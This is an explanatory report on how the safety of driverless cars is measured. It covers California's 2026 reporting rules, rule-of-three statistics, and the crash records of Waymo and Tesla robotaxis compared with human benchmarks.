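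Few outsiders could repeat the calculation, since it requires the company's logs, its driving software and its proprietary models of human behaviour. Lin and colleagues see a tension between access and independence, because the organisation best able to evaluate the system also has an interest in the result. They accept that a company's own analysis can be valid, but want its methods to be transparent and want independent researchers to repeat it where possible.

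### The rules since April 2026

California's new rules took effect on 28 April 2026 and ended the disengagement reports. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out what companies must report instead:

| | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployed driverless service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Takeovers after a system failure | Monthly | No | No |
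| Cars stuck in a traffic lane | No | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No |

The monthly reports began on 26 August. Since July, police have also been able to issue notices for traffic violations by driverless cars, and the company must send these notices to the DMV within 72 hours.

The rules still cover takeovers, but only those in response to a *system failure*, a malfunction that prevents the car from driving reliably. Companies must report these failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", according to the California DMV. They can't omit one just because their own model predicts that nothing would have happened. This is sensible because such predictions depend heavily on assumptions.

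Under the new wording, it is debatable whether anything has malfunctioned when every component works but the neural network plans a bad path. The old definition covered that case whenever safety required a takeover. The new one can be read broadly, since the DMV includes degraded performance and lists software issues and the actions of other road users among the causes. Under a narrow reading, companies would omit many of the driving mistakes that matter most once the car has no human supervisor.

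Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The State Assembly's briefing cites research finding that 58% of the crashes companies reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, so sudden stops are worth monitoring. But a company could lower its count of hard-braking events by limiting how hard its cars brake, as Uber did. From 20 metres per second, a car limited to 4.9 metres per second squared needs 41 metres to stop, compared with 25 metres for a car braking at 8. The braking figures therefore need to be read together with the collision reports.

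The mileage reports still don't separate city streets from freeways. Companies must give the coordinates of each system failure, but they only have to report total miles for each vehicle and type of permit. An outsider can therefore count the failures in central San Francisco but can't calculate the failure rate per mile there.

Supervised driving still counts towards permission to remove the driver. An ordinary car must first complete 50,000 test miles with a driver, and the company must submit its mileage and the previous year's system failures, collisions and hard braking. The mileage alone is weak evidence of safety, because even if the driver never took over, a car that crashed once every 17,000 miles on average would have about a 5% chance of covering the distance without a crash.

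California now collects both collision and mileage data from deployed fleets, with the first quarterly reports due by 30 September 2026. Dividing collisions by miles gives a crash rate for cars with nobody ready to take over, without needing to estimate $q$.

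## Waymo and Tesla without a driver: what crash records show

A car with nobody in the driver's seat produces no takeovers from inside, but its developers still need to find its mistakes. Waymo's Critic checks the millions of miles the fleet drives each week and flags even rough braking and awkward turns, which might once have led a test driver to take over.

When cars operate without a driver, the public can judge their safety by crash rates instead of takeover rates. But serious crashes are rare, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before having few or none is good evidence that it is safe.

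### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven $n$ miles without a certain kind of event, such as a death. If these events happen independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of such a clean record is

$$P(\text{no events}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

This chance falls to 5% when $\lambda n = -\ln 0.05 = 2.996$, or about 3. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore

$$\lambda_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

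If a fleet has driven $n$ miles without an event, the rule of three sets an upper limit of $3/n$ on its event rate per mile. At any higher rate, a clean record would have less than a 5% chance of happening. The limit is not an estimate, since the true rate could be far lower. With one event, the 3 becomes 4.74, and with three events, it becomes 7.75.

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used this argument to ask whether developers could prove a driverless car safe before selling it. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have had to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would have taken 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. According to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano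 and colleagues, the death rate was 1.20 by 2024. At that rate, the requirement falls to about 250 million miles.

Estimating a fleet's death rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate within 20% of the true rate would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish before launch whether the cars were safe, and that some uncertainty would remain even with other methods. Injuries are far more common, so a few million miles without an injury are enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

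### Tesla's 380,000 miles

In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI said the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, 2026). By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one notable incident per 127,000 miles.

Human drivers do much better than that by most definitions of "notable". The website Live in the Future calculated that a human driver would have had a 35% chance of the same clean record. That implies a human rate of about 2.8 crashes per million miles, so a clean record becomes convincing only after about 1.1 million miles.

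"Notable" also can't have meant every crash. Tesla's reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, include six driverless crashes in May and June alone.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo publishes the comparison with human drivers on its safety page:

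| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

These figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Injury crashes with pedestrians were 93% below the benchmark, and those with cyclists were 86% below it. According to Waymo, an earlier peer-reviewed study by its researchers covered 56.7 million miles and found similar reductions of 92% and 82%.

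Chance can't explain differences this large. The published reduction in the most serious category implies three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With three crashes, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate is $7.75/271.3$, or 0.029 per million miles, which is 86% below the human benchmark.

The record is less informative about deaths. Waymo has passed 250 million miles, but the rule of three applies only to a record without deaths, and Waymo doesn't report deaths separately. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference in the death rate. It accumulated these miles by putting its cars into service before the evidence on deaths was complete, as Kalra and Paddock had foreseen.

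### Building the human benchmark

Waymo can't simply use national crash statistics, because crash rates vary so much from place to place. It builds its benchmark in four steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total mileage for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
2. It gives more weight to the parts of each county where its own cars drive most.
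3. For injury crashes, it raises the human figure to allow for the 32% that people never report to the police. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.
4. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes.

A robotaxi fleet's crash rate should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile, not the number of crashes per mile. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A fleet's record resembles one driver's, because the other vehicle in a crash usually belongs to someone else. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Compared with the first figure, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would appear to crash 1.7 times as often as they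 do.

### The insurers' study

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside research body that American insurers fund, checked Waymo's record. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read federal crash reports on driverless and supervised cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% met that standard, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Of the crashes that did, 64 involved a Waymo car operating without a driver, over about 50 million miles.

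Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places and years. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The result isn't fully independent because Waymo supplied the mileage, but the researchers classified the crashes themselves.

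The two analyses agree less well city by city:

| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction, Waymo's analysis | Reduction in police-reportable crashes, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% increase |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | Not studied |

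Waymo's injury rate differs little between cities, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold. Most of the variation in Waymo's percentage reductions therefore comes from the human benchmark. Waymo's San Francisco rate is 90% below the benchmark for that city, but it would be only 73% below the Los Angeles benchmark.

IIHS based its Austin figure on a small sample from the first months of service there. The gap in San Francisco is harder to explain. Waymo's benchmark corrects for unreported injuries and gives extra weight to the dense areas where its cars drive. Scanlon and colleagues cite a study that put the density adjustment at just over 30% after Waymo opened its commercial service in the city. With neither adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 81%. Most of the gap must therefore come from other differences, such as the years covered and the less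 serious crashes that IIHS included.

### Objections to Waymo's figures

Some critics doubt the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is still 74%, down from 82%. The IIHS study is biased against Waymo because it counted every reportable Waymo crash but only the human crashes that people reported. IIHS estimates that about half of all crashes go unreported. If that held for these cities, the 68% reduction would become 84%.

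Another objection is that Waymo chooses its roads; analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that its cars drive only on urban roads it has already mapped. The area weighting largely corrects for this on city streets. The choice of roads also doesn't always favour Waymo. During early testing in San Francisco, its cars drove in areas with fewer crashes than the county average, but later they drove in areas with more. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are yearly averages. The figures also don't cover freeways or snow.

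Robotaxis also sometimes drive empty, so their crashes can injure fewer people. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell as much as crashes that caused an injury.

The objection that the software keeps changing is harder to answer. An average over 271 million miles combines many versions, and the next one could be worse. Those miles included three serious crashes, or about one per 90 million miles. A new version ten times as dangerous would still have about a 40% chance of driving 8 million miles without a serious crash. Waymo points out that researchers routinely pool versions in studies of other safety technology, and that recent miles weigh most in the average because the fleet has grown. Waymo judges each release by other means, including simulated scenarios, so the crash record can only confirm afterwards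 that this process has worked.

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that average human driving kills far too many people to be an acceptable standard for Waymo. The human average includes drunk, sleepy and distracted drivers. Waymo uses it to learn how road safety changes when its cars replace ordinary traffic. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. In simulations, Waymo does compare its cars with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver.

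### Tesla's driverless record since July

Tesla's driverless mileage grew quickly after the July announcement, to 3.1 million by 18 October, about two thirds of it in Austin. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) describes the safety report that Tesla published that month, which lists no injuries, no airbag deployments, and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It also estimates how many of each human drivers would have had over the same distance. These estimates make it possible to calculate how likely a human driver would be to match Tesla's record:

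| Event | Expected from human drivers in 3.1 million miles | Chance of none in 380,000 miles | Chance of none in 3.1 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 9.1 | 33% | 0.01% |
| Airbag deployment | 4.1 | 60% | 1.7% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | 0.52 | 94% | 59% |

In July, Tesla's record was compatible with ordinary human driving on all three measures. By October, it was much better than that of ordinary human drivers on the first two, provided Tesla counted its own crashes and human crashes the same way.

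Tesla may not count injury crashes the same way for robotaxis and human drivers. It counts a robotaxi injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. Its report mentions an excluded case in which a vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and the SUV's occupant went to hospital. Waymo would include such a crash. Tesla's estimate for human drivers works out at 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, close to Waymo's benchmark of 3.25 for Austin, which suggests that the estimate covers all injury crashes, not only those in which the human driver struck first.

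The federal reports allow a fairer count. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 crashes involving driverless Teslas in nearly two million miles to the end of September. One of them sent someone to hospital. One injury crash in two million miles is about the same as Waymo's rate in Austin, but the 95% upper limit is 2.4 per million. That limit is still somewhat lower than the human benchmark for Austin, though the benchmark describes the streets where Waymo drives, and the streets where Tesla drives may be easier.

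Crashes in Tesla's driverless fleet have grown more slowly than its mileage, although Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster. The fleet had nine crashes in roughly 400,000 miles by the end of July, and 15 more in roughly 1.5 million miles in August and September. Most were minor. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* gives a median pre-crash speed of 1 mph across all 43 of Tesla's robotaxi reports, including those with a safety monitor on board. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* puts the highest at 29 mph. None of the crashes happened on freeways, because the driverless service mostly avoids them. The record is therefore reassuring for slow city streets but provides no evidence about freeways.

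Raw federal crash counts are a poor way to compare the two companies. Tesla's driverless cars had about one reported crash per 83,000 miles. In 2025, Electrek calculated one per 98,600 miles for Waymo. But NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting in 2025, so Waymo's older reports include scrapes that Tesla's wouldn't. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or fixed objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

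Kothari could not break down the total of ten million miles announced on 2 December, so it is of little use for measuring safety. Tesla's driverless counter stood at 3.6 million on 25 October and was rising by about 75,000 a day. At that pace it would have reached about 6.5 million by the announcement. The ten million therefore reflects either very fast growth or the inclusion of supervised miles.

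### What Tesla's supervised miles predicted

Before January 2026, every Tesla robotaxi carried a safety monitor. The cars had 14 reported crashes in their first eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). They drove roughly 800,000 miles in that time, which works out to one crash per 57,000 miles. Fortune (2026) reported that Electrek called this almost four times the human rate. The comparison makes Tesla look worse than it should, because the 14 crashes include one in which a car backed into a pole or tree at 1 mph, which few people would report.

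Electrek also pointed out in 2025 that nobody outside Tesla knew how often the monitors had prevented a crash. Fortune (2025) reported that a passenger on one early ride saw the monitor step in at a railway crossing. Crash records would not include that intervention. The crash rate without monitors could therefore have been much higher than the rate with them.

Tesla's crash rate was slightly lower without monitors than with them, at one crash per 83,000 miles, though a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The monitors may have prevented few crashes. Tesla may also have improved the software, or removed the monitors first on the easiest streets. The published figures aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

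Tesla's figures for private owners are even less informative about its robotaxis. Owners who use its supervised driving software go around 5 million miles between major collisions and 1.5 million between minor ones, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* (O'Kane, 2025). The 1.5 million miles is 26 times the distance between crashes for the robotaxis with monitors. A human was ready to take over in both cases, and much of the gap must come from differences in what counts as a crash and from the roads, since owners also use the software on motorways.

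Treating each critical disengagement as a likely crash would have overestimated the driverless fleet's crashes by a factor of hundreds. The volunteers' logs from 2025 show one critical disengagement per 342 miles. At that rate, the fleet would have had about 5,800 critical situations in two million miles, but it reported 24 crashes. If the rate had carried over, only one critical takeover in 240 would have prevented a reportable crash. It probably didn't carry over, since the robotaxis use newer, modified software on selected streets.

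Tesla still tests cars with drivers, and those crashes go into a separate federal database. In September its two-seat Cybercab had four such crashes, including one at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway and two that caused minor injuries. Tesla withheld the descriptions as confidential business information, so outsiders can't tell what the software did.

### Takeovers from a distance

People can still help a driverless car over a radio link. Waymo's remote staff give the car advice, which it can accept or reject. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, Waymo wrote that its staff had never driven a car remotely in service, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. The company said it had a tool that lets a trained employee move a blocked car out of a traffic lane at up to 2 mph, but had used it only in training.

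Tesla's remote operators do drive its robotaxis, and they have crashed five times. In July 2025 a safety monitor in Austin couldn't get a stationary robotaxi to move. A remote operator took control, drove over the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Another operator hit a construction barrier at 9 mph. The other three crashes were into a tree stump, a parked SUV and a dumpster, the last two at 1 mph or less. Motorhead found no crash in which a remote operator was driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

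These were takeovers in the ordinary sense of the word. Unlike a test driver's takeovers, remote ones rarely prevent an imminent crash, because a remote operator needs time to receive a request and look around. Remote help mainly gets stuck cars moving again. In four of Tesla's five cases, the car had already stopped or could not continue.

A driverless crash rate therefore measures the safety of the car and its remote staff together. That is the right figure for judging the risk to other road users, but it doesn't show how well the car would drive alone. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how often each fleet asks for help, and Tesla does not disclose how often its remote operators step in. A rate of help requests would also have some of the same faults as a takeover rate. A company could lower it by training cars to ask less often, even if some then drove into closed roads without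 asking.

### Harm without a collision

Some of the most serious failures of 2026 barely affect crash statistics. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* lists several that led to recalls, which for robotaxis are usually software updates. Waymo issued one recall after several cars drove into flooded streets, and another because its cars had entered closed roads and construction zones. In July Zoox recalled more than a hundred vehicles that could not recognise smoke, after one drove into an active emergency.

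Robotaxis have also broken US rules that require drivers to stop for school buses while children get on and off. NHTSA is looking into reports that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). Nobody was hurt in those cases. In July NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency crews. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance, a patient could die as a result, but the car's crash record would not include the death.

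Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and the two vehicles behind it collide with each other, the crash doesn't count. The exclusion is fair because police data treat human drivers the same way, but it could hide a danger if robotaxis stop unexpectedly more often than people do.

Sudden braking can injure people even without a collision. A TechCrunch investigation of workplace injury records, cited by Engadget, found that Waymo's and Zoox's cars had injured dozens of test drivers in 2025. The drivers suffered sprains and whiplash, most often because the car braked hard, in many cases for debris that wasn't there. Uber had suppressed hard braking in 2018 partly to avoid such false alarms. The injuries show that there is still a trade-off between braking for false alarms and failing to brake for real hazards, although neither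 crash reports nor takeover rates would reveal it.

### Federal standards still in development

The United States has no federal standard for how well an automated car must drive. In late July 2026 NHTSA said it was speeding up work on the first such standards, according to an opinion piece in Streetsblog. Until they are ready, the agency relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls, all of which come after the cars are on the road.

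NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal data alone. Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, wrote in December 2025 that only Waymo had released enough data for a rigorous analysis. IIHS considers the current reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Its researchers had to read the crash descriptions one by one, which Teoh and colleagues call unsustainable as fleets grow. That method also fails when a company withholds the descriptions.

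The Streetsblog piece argues that the new standards should test unusual situations as well as ordinary driving. A manufacturer would have to show what its car does when a police officer's signals contradict the traffic lights, or when the software's confidence falls. The author also wants limits on what remote staff may authorise, and a log of every action they take.
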